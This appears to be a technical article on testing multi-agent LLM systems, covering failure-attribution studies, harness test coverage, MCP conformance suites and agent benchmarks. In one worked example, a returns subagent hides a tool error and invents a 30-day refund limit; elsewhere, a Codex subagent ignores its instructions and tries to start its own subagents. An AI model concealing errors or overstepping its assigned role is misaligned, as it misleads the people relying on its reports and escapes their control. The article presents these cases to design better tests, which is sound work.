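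Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe one of these runs in *DeFA*, in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, a web agent retrieved a table with the right data. At step 16, an assistant overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The decisive step is 16, because the web agent had already supplied the data the assistant needed.

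Their method, DeFA, has a model map which steps used content from which earlier ones. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Deng and colleagues compared it with older methods on the same 184 runs. In the all-at-once method, a model reads the whole transcript and names the agent and step. In binary search, it repeatedly picks the half of the transcript that contains the error. The results with one 2026 model, GLM-5.2, were:

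| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA is far better than the all-at-once method at naming the exact step, but its lead almost disappears when answers within three steps of the correct one also count. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the all-at-once method did slightly better on this looser measure, 72.8% to 69.0%. DeFA may therefore add little for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it is more useful for an automatic repair system that acts on the exact step.

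Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the set includes only runs where the error turned success into failure, so the cause is known. On 300 text runs from this set, again with GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time and the all-at-once method 69.7%. Injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but some of the gap between the two datasets probably comes from the labels in the older one.

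In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the logs, which contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. The researchers collected 220 failed runs with full records. Their method identified the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time without the agents' inputs and the details of the system, compared with 66% and 30% with them.

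Even experts with a complete transcript often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code. Agreement seems higher on shorter, more structured tasks. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on customer-service runs that averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs that averaged 120.

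Some disagreement comes from differing definitions of blame. Suppose a subagent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the subagent is to blame, because correcting its step would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until it missed the error. Both are worth fixing. *CatchBench* (2026) likewise notes that a run may contain poor steps besides the decisive one.

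### What a suite needs

Tests that isolate each place where a failure can occur make the failure easier to locate. A component test runs one subagent alone on fixed inputs. For the returns subagent, each test supplies an instruction, the customer's message, an order and a policy, and checks the report. A wrong report must come from the subagent's tool use or its writing. Some of the instructions should come from real transcripts, because a subagent that handles a test designer's careful instructions may fail on the vague ones that its parent writes.

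A handoff test runs the parent until it delegates, then checks the message it sends. Code can check that the message contains the order number, and an LLM judge can assess whether the parent asked the right question. The test should also check what reaches the subagent, since the harness may shorten the message or omit the earlier conversation.

The parent agent needs tests that give it prewritten subagent reports, some of them incomplete or wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. A test could give the parent an empty report and require it to ask again.

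End-to-end tests are still necessary. If each of the five places works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole delegation works only 77% of the time. Parts can also interact badly even when each works as designed, which is why *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that component checks cannot replace checks of the whole system. For long tasks that change stored data, Anthropic recommends checking the state at a few intermediate points as well as at the end. The shop could do this after the identity check, the approval and the payment.

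End-to-end tests can also show whether the subagents are worth having. Anthropic's research system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on its internal evaluation, but multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while agents generally used four times as many. The comparison needs repeating as models improve. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) was advising developers on when to use fewer subagents.

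When an end-to-end test fails, the developer needs a trace that links the agents' runs. Each subagent's run should record the IDs of its parent's run and of the step that started it. The trace should include the exact input the subagent received, its tool calls and their results, its report, and the version of the report that reached the parent. It should also show which agent made any request for approval.

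With such a trace, a developer can replace the subagent's report with a correct one and rerun the parent from that point. If the parent now succeeds in most of several trials, the original report was the problem. If it still fails, the parent has a fault of its own. Reruns can't replace good records, since Chen and colleagues found that letting their method rerun parts of a failed run raised its accuracy in identifying the faulty step only from 30% to 33%. After finding the cause, the developer can turn the saved input into a regression test. The test is likely to be useful, since *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) finds that a fixed system often fails in a limited number of ways and that these failures tend to recur.

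### A pass that hides a failed subagent

Suppose the shop refunds damaged goods within 14 days of delivery, and the lamp arrived 10 days ago. The subagent looks up the order and gets the right date, but the policy tool returns an error. The subagent leaves out the error and reports that the lamp qualifies under a 30-day limit, which it made up. The first agent proposes the $150 refund, an employee approves it, and the customer gets the money. The database and the final message are both correct, so the end-to-end test passes. The run would not enter a dataset such as Who&When, which contains only failed runs.

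The same behaviour would produce a wrong refund for a lamp that arrived 20 days ago. If the policy tool fails in one run in ten, and one customer in ten asks between day 15 and day 30, both happen in one run in 100. An end-to-end suite of 50 independent runs with the same mix of requests would have a 61% chance of missing the problem.

A component test can make the policy tool fail every time and require the subagent to report that it could not read the policy. If the tool worked, the subagent would read the 14-day limit and answer correctly about a 20-day-old order, so the test would miss the problem. A team can also check the linked trace of every end-to-end run. If a report cites the returns policy, the subagent's run must contain a successful call to the policy tool. Once the subagent is fixed, the parent needs a new test case. When the subagent reports "I could not read the policy",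 the parent must try again or ask an employee, and must not propose the refund.

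## What the tests of ten open-source agents exercise

The harness carries every message between a model, its tools and its subagents, so a bug there can ruin a run even if the model makes no mistake. For example, if the shop's harness dropped the policy tool's error message, the subagent could not report it. In October 2026, Xiong and colleagues measured how thoroughly developers test the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents. Each project had at least 10,000 GitHub stars, a recent release and a test suite that the researchers could run. Six of the agents write or review code. The other four are Browser Use, which operates a web browser, GPT Researcher, which writes research reports, RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, and OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant.

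### Code that depends on the model's output

Some harness code does the same thing whatever the model writes, such as loading settings. Xiong and colleagues were most interested in LLM-dependent harness code, which either uses a value from the model's output or runs only if that output meets some condition. This example parses a model's tool calls and dispatches them, which means running the tools they name:

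```
prepare_workspace()
reply = ask_model(messages)
for call in reply.tool_calls:
    if call.name not in TOOLS:
        errors += 1
    else:
        arguments = json.loads(call.arguments)
        results.append(TOOLS[call.name](**arguments))
```

Everything from the loop onwards is LLM-dependent. This includes the line that counts errors, which uses no text from the model but runs only if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. The first line is not LLM-dependent because it runs before the model replies.

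A developer can test this code without a real model by scripting the reply. Two tests, one where the reply calls a real tool and one where it names a nonexistent tool, run every line and both outcomes of the condition. But if the model writes malformed arguments, the parser raises an error that this code doesn't handle, and the run crashes. The two tests would miss this despite their 100% coverage.

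The researchers built a tool to find LLM-dependent code in real projects. It starts at each call to a model and follows the output through assignments, function calls and conditions. On average, this code makes up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, probably because much of it decides what to do with the model's reply.

### Coverage and mutation scores

The table shows how much of the LLM-dependent code the developers' own tests cover, and the mutation score for that code.

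| Agent | Lines of code in project | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 166,300 | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 161,700 | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 851,000 | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 194,800 | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | 20,200 | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 12,700 | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 70,900 | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 20,900 | 27% | 26% | 17% |
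| GPT Researcher | 30,700 | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 44,500 | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| **Average** | | **44%** | **41%** | **34%** |

These averages are low, but so is coverage for the projects as a whole, where tests cover an average of 49% of lines and 37% of branches. LLM-dependent code has slightly lower line coverage and slightly higher branch coverage than that, so the averages don't show that developers neglect it in particular.

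On average, the mutation scores are lower than the coverage figures. About 38% of the inserted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% went undetected even though a test ran the altered code, so the tests missed more than four in ten of the faults they reached.

### Kimi Code's reusable fakes

Kimi Code and Roo Code are about the same size and have similar numbers of tests, 595 and 549, but Kimi Code's tests cover far more of the LLM-dependent code. All ten projects replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared reply. A mock is enough to test the code that first receives the reply. Deeper code is harder to reach because the reply must first pass through several components, and each requires specific fields, state and order of events. For instance, a tool's result has to correspond to the call that requested it. Xiong and colleagues call these requirements agent-harness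 contracts.

Kimi Code has shared test utilities that meet many of these requirements automatically. Helper functions produce model replies with all the necessary fields, such as a tool call or the end of a turn, and fake models return whole sequences of replies. Local servers imitate the connection to a model provider, and other fakes replace the environment where tools run. A developer can start from a valid run and change one detail. With similar utilities, the lamp shop could script a model that proposes a $150 refund, is denied and then proposes $120, and check that the harness holds the new proposal too.

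OpenClaw's tests also contain many mocks, but its developers organised them less systematically, so anyone writing a new test often has to set up the surrounding state again. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the scores, and OpenClaw still has the third-highest line coverage of the ten agents. The agents at the bottom of the table simply have few tests, with 75 for RD-Agent and 47 for GPT Researcher.

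*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which tests use scripted model replies, record a trace of the run and check the trace automatically. It reports higher coverage and faster fault diagnosis in its case studies, but the evaluation is qualitative.

### Which decisions the tests miss

Coverage also varies with what the code decides. Xiong and colleagues took a random sample of 700 branch conditions from the LLM-dependent code of all ten agents. The tests exercised every outcome of about a quarter of them, some outcomes of another quarter, and no outcome of the remaining half. Two annotators labelled each condition by its role in the agent. Four of the six roles were:

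| Role of the decision | Number in sample | Every outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tool calls | 165 | 38% |
| Handling feedback from tools and the environment | 87 | 18% |
| Recovering from errors | 51 | 18% |
| Agent orchestration | 98 | 14% |

Tool calls are relatively easy to test because each tool has a schema that lists its arguments and their types, so a tester can write a valid call and then vary it. Orchestration code, which controls how the steps and agents of a run fit together, is harder to test because it often depends on what has already happened. In the lamp shop, checking how the harness handles a refund with no amount takes one scripted reply. Checking that it stops delegating after three failures takes three delegations, three failed subagent runs, reports that match the right requests, and a failure count that carries over between delegations. Error recovery is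 also harder to test because the test first has to produce a convincing error.

The annotators also labelled how each condition makes its decision. Policy guards, which check whether a rule permits an action, were tested most thoroughly, with every outcome tested in 15 of 30 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. The result may also overstate how well the guards are tested, because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "deny". This covers both outcomes of the guard without checking whether the real policy would give the right answer.

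Some of these differences may come from the agents rather than the decisions. The sample pools all ten projects, so a role that is common in RD-Agent's code would look poorly tested even if it were no harder to test than the others. But the schema explanation fits another result. Tests exercised every outcome for 43% of the conditions that inspect the contents of a tool call, compared with only 18% of those that inspect the model's free text, which has no schema.

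### HarnessTester

To fill these gaps, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which has a language model write tests for LLM-dependent code that existing tests miss. It prompts the model to follow the agent-harness contracts, for example by giving a fake reply the same structure as a real one. The model can also request the definition of any class or function it needs, so it can check which fields an "Action" object must have before writing a fake one. HarnessTester runs the tests, finds what they still miss and repeats the process.

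With two hours per project and GPT-5 mini as the model, HarnessTester raised line coverage of LLM-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points. The best general-purpose test generator for each project raised it by about 15 points on average. Without the support for contracts, HarnessTester's gain fell to about 13 points. That drop is better evidence that realistic fakes matter than the comparison between Kimi Code and OpenClaw. But two hours made little difference to a project as large as OpenClaw, where the tests caught only 185 more of 46,967 inserted faults.

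Inserted faults may not resemble real ones, so the researchers also collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed in the ten agents. All involved LLM-dependent code, and none of the tests that existed at the time could expose them. The researchers told each test generator which function or class contained the bug, but not what the bug was. A test counted as a detection if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one, and if manual review confirmed that it had exposed the same bug.

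HarnessTester found 43 of the 250 bugs, and the best general-purpose test generators found two. Those generators are a weak benchmark because they were not designed for agents. Without contract support, HarnessTester found 15, so the contracts account for most of its advantage. Even with contracts and the bugs' locations, it missed 83% of the bugs. Another seven of its tests passed the automatic check, but review showed that they were false alarms. One left a required field out of a tool call and checked for handling that the harness's developers had never promised.

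The researchers then ran HarnessTester on 100 functions from each agent's latest version, with OpenHands now split into two codebases. They inspected every failed test by hand and identified 122 genuine bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers have confirmed 69 of the 88. Eleven of the other 19 were in Roo Code, whose developers had archived the project and could no longer receive reports. Generating the tests cost $82 in total, excluding the time spent on inspection. Xiong and colleagues do not report how many failures they dismissed.

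One of the new bugs leaked confidential data. Browser Use can save a history of its actions to a file, and is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders first. The function that cleans a list handled text and dictionaries but left nested lists unchanged, so any secret an agent entered in a table, which is a list of rows, went into the file. A test with some text, a dictionary and a number in the list would cover every branch of that function without revealing the leak. HarnessTester's test put a fake token in a table row, saved the history and searched the file for the token. The developers have since fixed the bug.

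Browser Use already had tests in this area. Dai and colleagues' survey of 157 agent projects mentions Browser Use tests which check that sensitive values do not appear in the results of actions. Those tests cover a different route by which the same secret could leak.

### How other projects test their agents

An earlier survey, *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), sampled tests from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them. In the sample, 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests covered tools and supporting parts such as parsers and databases. Only about 5% of the tests covered the model, and about 1% covered the prompts. About 1% of the application tests used DeepEval, a testing library that can score an agent's output with an LLM judge.

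Prompts matter because a change to the model can alter how an agent responds to them. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that used to switch on the lights when someone said it was too dark to read. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks first. Tests of the code would still pass because the code hasn't changed.

The survey may underestimate how often teams check for this, since it counted only Python functions whose names mark them as tests. It would miss a team that evaluates its prompts with a separate script. Ten projects supplied about 70% of the application tests, and the sample kept those proportions, so the results for applications largely describe how those ten projects test.

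Dai and colleagues searched more widely and counted projects instead of tests. They found conventional tests in 87% of projects, security or safety tests in 61%, and evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks in 50%. The evaluations in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. Only eight of the 157 projects, or 5%, had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

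A project counts towards the 61% if it has even one security test, so the figure doesn't show that developers test security thoroughly. Huo and colleagues cite a study in which only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements combined. They also point out that developers often inspect an agent's transcripts in a separate monitoring tool while debugging, but rarely turn what they find into automated tests.

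### What a scripted model cannot show

Code coverage does not measure whether the model chooses well. When a test uses a fake model, the developer writes the model's choices in advance, so every such test would still pass if the team replaced the real model with a much worse one.

Bug reports show how much this leaves out. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bugs that appeared only when a model responded in a particular way. They came from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. The most common symptom, in 108 cases, was a silent error, where the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result. The study included only reports that had attracted some discussion, so these numbers don't show how often each problem occurs in use.

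A scripted model is well suited to testing for some of these bugs. In CrewAI, a model made a call to question another agent but didn't specify which one. The harness filled the gap with an empty value, and the user saw a raw Python error. A test can script that incomplete call and require the harness to return a useful message to the model. In Gemini CLI, the model wrote a valid code-change description containing backticks, and the command line runs any text between backticks as a command. Any scripted reply with backticks would have exposed the bug.

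The largest group of bugs, 67 of the 255, began when the model ignored its instructions, and 54 of those were silent. In one Codex case, the main agent started a subagent and gave it a copy of the conversation, with a note to treat the next message as its own task. The subagent ignored the note, acted as if it were the main agent and tried to start its own subagents. Developers seem to find such bugs harder to fix in code than those caused by unexpected tool arguments. They merged a change to the harness for only 11 of the 67 bugs caused by ignored instructions, compared with 22 of the 62 caused by unexpected tool arguments. They attributed another 22 of the 67 to the model.

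The Codex bug needs two kinds of test. The first uses a scripted subagent that keeps starting others, and checks that the harness stops it at a fixed limit. The second gives the real model the copied conversation in repeated trials, and a grader checks whether the subagent does the task it was given. These trials may not increase line coverage, but they measure how often the model ignores the note, which the scripted test cannot do.

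## Conformance tests for the Model Context Protocol

When an agent's tools run on a separate server, different teams often write the agent and the server, and each relies on the other to follow the Model Context Protocol. A conformance test checks one side at a time by sending it a message, or waiting for one, and comparing what happens with what the specification requires. The test does not need a real model, and it does not measure how well an agent chooses and uses its tools.

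### The protocol surface

The protocol surface is everything an agent offers or consumes through the protocol. The table lists its main parts, with one test for each. The tests follow the July 28, 2026 revision and assume the lamp shop's refund tool is on an MCP server.

| Part of the surface | Side under test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering tools | Server | Request the tool list over two connections as the same user, and check that both lists contain the same tools. |
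| Calling tools | Server | Call the refund tool with a word as the amount, and check that the server returns an error and issues no refund. |
| Resources | Server | Read the returns policy, and check that it matches the original and that the result states how long the client may reuse it. |
| Prompts | Server | Request a reply template with a customer's name as the argument, and check that the name appears in the text. |
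| Requests for user input | Client | Answer a refund call with a question, and check that the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. |
| Long-running tasks | Server | Start an export of a year's refunds, ask for its status until it finishes, and check that the export is complete. |
| Errors | Server | Request a policy that does not exist, and check for error code −32602. |
| Authorization | Client | Send an authorization response that names the wrong issuer, and check that the client does not use the code in it. |

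An agent that uses a server's tools is on the client side. To test it, a team can replace the server with a scripted one, just as harness tests replace the model. The scripted server can return an error, send a huge result or remove a tool between two calls, which a real server can rarely be made to do. An agent can also be on the server side, as a tool that other agents call, and then it needs tests that call it through that tool.

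### The official suite

The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* tests both clients and servers. To test a client, it starts a test server, runs the client against it and checks the messages they exchange. To test a server, it connects as a client, sends requests and checks the responses. A project can list the scenarios it expects to fail. The run then reports a problem if an unlisted scenario fails or a listed one passes, so the project has to keep the list up to date.

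The protocol's maintainers use the suite to grade the official libraries, or SDKs. According to the Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a library needs a pass rate of 100% for the top tier and 80% for the second. The rate excludes experimental features, pending or disputed tests, and extensions such as long-running tasks, so a library can score 100% while failing some scenarios. For example, *Conformance evidence*, the test record of an Elixir project, lists 50 scenarios run for the July revision. The project passed all 37 that counted towards its score but failed nine of the other 13, all nine of them about long-running tasks.

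Leaving those nine out is reasonable because the project does not offer tasks, so no client should try to use them. But Plain, a web framework, lists scenarios that test requests for user input as expected failures because it has not implemented that feature. Its test run can succeed even though a refund server built on it could not ask a customer to confirm the amount during a call. A team choosing a library should therefore read the list of expected failures as well as the test result.

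### What MCPGuard found in the official libraries

Most developers use an official library instead of writing the protocol code themselves. If the library lacks a check, so does every client and server built on it, unless the developer adds one. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the official Python and TypeScript libraries for missing checks. It defines a conformance gap as a constraint that the specification declares but the library does not enforce.

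Structural constraints come from a machine-readable schema and cover matters such as required message fields, number ranges and web address formats. Behavioural constraints come from the specification's text and often depend on earlier messages. For example, if a client declares that it can show the user a form but cannot send the user to a web page, the server must not request a web page, even if the request is valid on its own.

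MCPGuard finds structural gaps by comparing the schema with the Python library field by field. One gap involves costPriority, which specifies how much a low cost matters when a server asks the client's model to generate text. The schema limits costPriority to the range from 0 to 1, but the library defines it as a decimal number with no limits. MCPGuard then passed 1001 to the library's real validation code, which accepted it.

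MCPGuard uses a language model for behavioural constraints because a program cannot compare a sentence with code so directly. It collects sentences that contain words such as MUST, finds the functions that seem relevant to each, and asks GPT-5.5 three times whether a required check is missing. If most answers are yes, the constraint becomes a candidate. MCPGuard then examines the surrounding code and, where it can, runs the forbidden sequence of messages against the library.

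Only five of the model's 39 behavioural candidates survived this last step, compared with 27 of its 44 structural ones. In one rejected case, the function the model read did not check for requests sent before the connection was ready, but an outer layer of the library already refused them.

MCPGuard confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one, and the libraries' developers reproduced them. Seven occur in both, so the 32 findings represent 25 different gaps. Of the 27 structural findings, 21 concern the format of web addresses, address templates or encoded data. There may be more gaps, because MCPGuard skipped behavioural rules when it found no relevant code and did not count them as gaps. It skipped 28% of the 485 behavioural rules for the Python library and 30% for the TypeScript one.

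### Why tests of running servers missed the gaps

Sun and colleagues also ran the official suite on the same versions of the libraries. Both libraries passed all 42 applicable checks, as well as every required check in a second suite from the company Yaw Labs. Neither suite exposed any of the 32 findings.

Both suites test endpoints, which are running clients or servers. Here they tested each library's reference server, mainly with valid messages, so they could not show whether the server would accept invalid values they never sent. Adding invalid values to the tests may not be enough, because a test client built on the same library may refuse to send them. The tester then needs a raw client that writes the message without the library. Sending requests to a server with a raw client still would not expose the gap in costPriority, because the server sends that value to the client.

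To find out whether the gaps reach real users, Sun and colleagues used a raw client to probe 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from providers including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A connecting client can give the addresses of its website and icon, and all 32 servers accepted malformed values for both. The researchers also requested a resource with a malformed address. Of the 21 servers that supported resource requests, 15 rejected the address, five looked for the resource and reported that it did not exist, and one accepted the request.

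Accepting a malformed website address is not necessarily a security problem, because the address does no harm if the server never opens or displays it. The resource requests suggest that many servers check an address just before using it. Sun and colleagues point out that an outside probe cannot distinguish a fault in the library from one in the server's own code, although a shared cause is likely when all 32 servers behave the same way.

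The same method works for a team's own tools. If the refund tool's schema limits the amount to $500, the suite should send $500 and $501 from a raw client and check that the server accepts the first and rejects the second.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

MCPGuard tested the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol. *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog for the final July specification, confirms several changes that make some older tests obsolete and require new ones.

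Previously, a client and server began with a handshake to exchange their versions and capabilities. Vaswani (2026) explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the handshake was mandatory, but session IDs were optional for the server. The new revision removes both the handshake and session IDs. Every request now carries the client's version and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. Tests that expect a server to refuse requests before the handshake no longer apply. A suite should instead send a request with an unsupported version and expect the matching error, and send consecutive requests to different copies of the server. The client's description of itself, including the web addresses that the public servers failed to check, can now accompany every request.

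A server that needs to keep information between calls can give the model an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, to pass back as an argument. The Model Context Protocol project prefers this to a hidden session because the model can see the identifier and use it with several tools. However, the model may pass the wrong identifier, so a suite needs trials with two open baskets and a test that the server rejects an identifier belonging to another customer.

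A server can now request user input without keeping a connection open. It returns its question as a result marked "input_required", and the client repeats the call with the answer. The server can attach a record of its progress, which the client sends back so that any copy of the server can continue. For the lamp refund, one test should check that the first call issues no refund and that the repeated call issues exactly one. Another should change the amount in the record from $150 to $1,500 and check that the server rejects the altered record, because a client could make the same change. Teams that wrote tests from the May release candidate should also check that their tests use "input_required", since the example in the release candidate used "inputRequired".

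Lost connections are riskier for tools that move money. Under the old revision, a client could resume an interrupted response. Now the response is lost, and the client must resend the request with a new ID. If the server issues a refund just before the connection breaks, the second request looks like a new one, and the server may pay twice. A test can break the connection at that moment and count the refunds.

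HTTP requests must now name the method and the tool in their headers as well as in the body. A gateway between client and server can then, for example, allow order lookups and block refunds without reading the body. This is safe only if the server rejects requests whose headers and body don't match. The suite should therefore send a request whose header names the lookup tool and whose body calls the refund tool, and check that the server rejects it.

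The revision deprecates three features. Roots let a client tell a server which folders to work in, Sampling lets a server use the client's model, and Logging sends the server's log messages to the client. All three will keep working for at least twelve months, including in any version the project publishes during that time. The costPriority gap is in Sampling, so it still matters for clients that support that feature. Many clients will also connect to servers that follow the old revision. The new revision requires every result to include its type, but a client must treat a result without a type from an older server as complete, and that needs a test as well.

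### A required test for each new standard

The Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, which govern proposals to change the specification, also require conformance tests. A proposal that changes observable behaviour cannot become final until the official suite has a scenario for it and a reference implementation passes that scenario. A separate file must link every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal to a check or to a documented reason for not testing it.

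According to the Model Context Protocol project's original proposal for this rule, tests used to be written after a standard was final, if at all, and sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant libraries behaved differently. A reference implementation alone does not prevent such differences, because it shows only one valid way to build the feature.

The rule does not apply to standards that were already final, so their requirements may remain untested. It could also miss another gap like the one in costPriority. If a range appears only in the schema, no sentence with MUST or SHOULD describes it, and the file can be complete without a check for it. Tests generated from the schema, with values just inside and outside each limit, would check these ranges.

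### Faults in real MCP servers

Servers also fail for reasons that have little to do with the protocol's rules. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, studied faults in servers built with the official Python library. They started with 13,555 code repositories and narrowed them to 279 with some popularity, recent activity and genuine MCP features. A language model picked out the bug reports among the closed issues, leaving 3,282 after it removed duplicates and other unsuitable reports. The researchers grouped these by topic and found 407 that concerned MCP. Two of them then read and labelled each report, discarding 24 whose cause they could not establish. Some reports described several faults, so the final taxonomy has 419 labels in five classes:

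| Class | Labels | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and tools | 133 | 32% | A tool's schema does not match the arguments it receives. |
| Server and host | 120 | 29% | The host looks for the server's program in the wrong folder. |
| Server setup | 115 | 27% | A package that the server needs is missing. |
| Documentation | 29 | 7% | An example configuration contains a mistake. |
| General programming | 22 | 5% | A typing error makes the server crash. |

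Many of these faults occur before the client and server exchange any messages. The official suite connects to a server that is already running, so it cannot detect a missing package or a wrong path. Detecting these faults requires an installation test that sets up the server on a clean machine and starts it from the host's own configuration file. Windows should have a separate test because it accounted for 14 of the 21 faults in which a server was incompatible with its platform.

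Logging can also break the connection. A local server sends protocol messages by printing them to its standard output. If it prints log messages there too, the host tries to read them as protocol messages and fails. A test can turn on the most detailed logging and check that every line on standard output is a valid protocol message.

Taraghi and colleagues also surveyed people who work with MCP. More respondents had encountered problems with handling tool responses (67%) than any other kind of problem, although these accounted for only 18 of the 419 labels. A tool call can succeed and still return a result that is too long for the model or in a format the host cannot read. For the lamp shop, a good test would request the order history of the customer with the most orders.

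The researchers collected 10,756 email addresses but received only 41 valid survey responses, so the survey's percentages are rough. The shares in the table are also approximate, because the model that picked out bug reports agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a sample of 40 issues. The study excludes faults in the official libraries, which are the faults MCPGuard looks for. The survey took place within a year of MCP's release, long before the July revision changed how clients and servers connect.

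### Agents exposed as tools

In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which each agent is an MCP server with a single tool. A user describes a subject, such as a library with books and authors, and a coordinating agent passes the description to a second agent, which writes a data model. A third agent checks its syntax, and a fourth checks whether it matches the description. If either finds a mistake, the coordinator requests another attempt. Only the second and fourth agents use a language model.

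From outside, such an agent looks like any other tool, with a name, a description, an input format and a result. A conformance test would pass if the agent returned a well-formed but useless answer. If the lamp shop made its returns subagent available in this way, a suite could call the tool and check the following:

- **Missing context.** The caller supplies only an order number. The agent should ask why the customer is returning the lamp, or report that it needs to know.
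- **Internal failure.** As in the earlier component test, the policy tool fails, and the result that the caller receives must report the error.
- **Simultaneous callers.** Two agents ask about different customers at the same time. Neither result may contain the other customer's details. Taraghi and colleagues found two reports of data leaking between sessions.
- **Requests for a person.** The agent needs an answer from an employee. Its question must reach the application that person uses, and the answer must return to the right call.

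When a test fails, the developer still has to find out what happened inside the agent. Predoaia and colleagues note that MCP has no built-in identifier for a whole collaboration between agents. The July revision specifies how a request can carry a trace ID, so a test can check that the inner agent's run appears in the caller's trace.

The researchers also built the system with Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. That version took 1,898 lines of code, compared with 1,255 for MCP, but A2A has built-in support for multi-turn conversations, while MCP leaves the developer to keep track of them. In A2A, an agent can answer a request with a task, which may end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or pause until it receives more information or authorization.

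The A2A project has its own conformance suite, the Technology Compatibility Kit, which runs tests against a live A2A server. Sun and colleagues describe *AgentRFC*, a research tool that turns the rules of agent protocols into a formal model, searches the model for violations and replays them against real libraries. A team that offers an agent through A2A should have its own suite put a task into each possible state. For example, a returns task that lacks the delivery date should pause, resume under the same task ID once the caller supplies the date, and return an answer that uses it.

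## Benchmarks that run agents on real protocol servers

Suppose the description of the shop's refund tool gives the unit as dollars, but the code expects cents. An agent refunding $150 sends 150, and the customer gets $1.50. Every message follows the protocol, so the conformance tests pass. To catch this mistake, a team has to run a real model on the server and check the result.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,000 tasks using 36 real MCP servers, which together offer 220 tools. The tools include web search, databases, documents, maps, market data and code repositories. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, has published 500 of the tasks and keeps the other 500 private so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

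### How the tasks are built

People wrote the tasks, and other people reviewed them. Each request is a single message that usually takes three to six tool calls, and most requests need more than one server. In about a third of the tasks, the agent must see the result of one call before choosing the next. The writers were not allowed to name a tool or server in the request, and they had to avoid questions that a model could answer from memory or whose answers change over time.

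For each task, the agent sees 10 to 25 tools and needs three to seven of them. The rest are distractors, which look relevant but do not help. Many come from the same servers as the necessary tools, so recognising the right server is not enough.

Scale AI asked writers to use neglected servers, but the tasks are still spread unevenly across servers. 155 tasks require the web-scraping server Oxylabs, while only four require Context7, which supplies software documentation. A high score is therefore almost no evidence that an agent uses Context7 well.

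### One request, five claims

In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about controls on online advertising. The user also asks which of the company's campaigns from 2015 to 2023 had the highest engagement rate, and for its start date and locality. The agent needs three of its 15 tools, one to search for papers on arXiv and two to search and query the company's Notion workspace. The other 12 tools are distractors, including three other Notion tools, four Slack tools and two that read a separate memory store.

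The correct answer consists of five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, a three-way tie between campaigns at 15%, the campaigns' start dates and their localities. An LLM judge compares the agent's final answer with each claim and gives 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for wrong or missing. The average score is the task's coverage, and the agent passes if it is at least 0.75.

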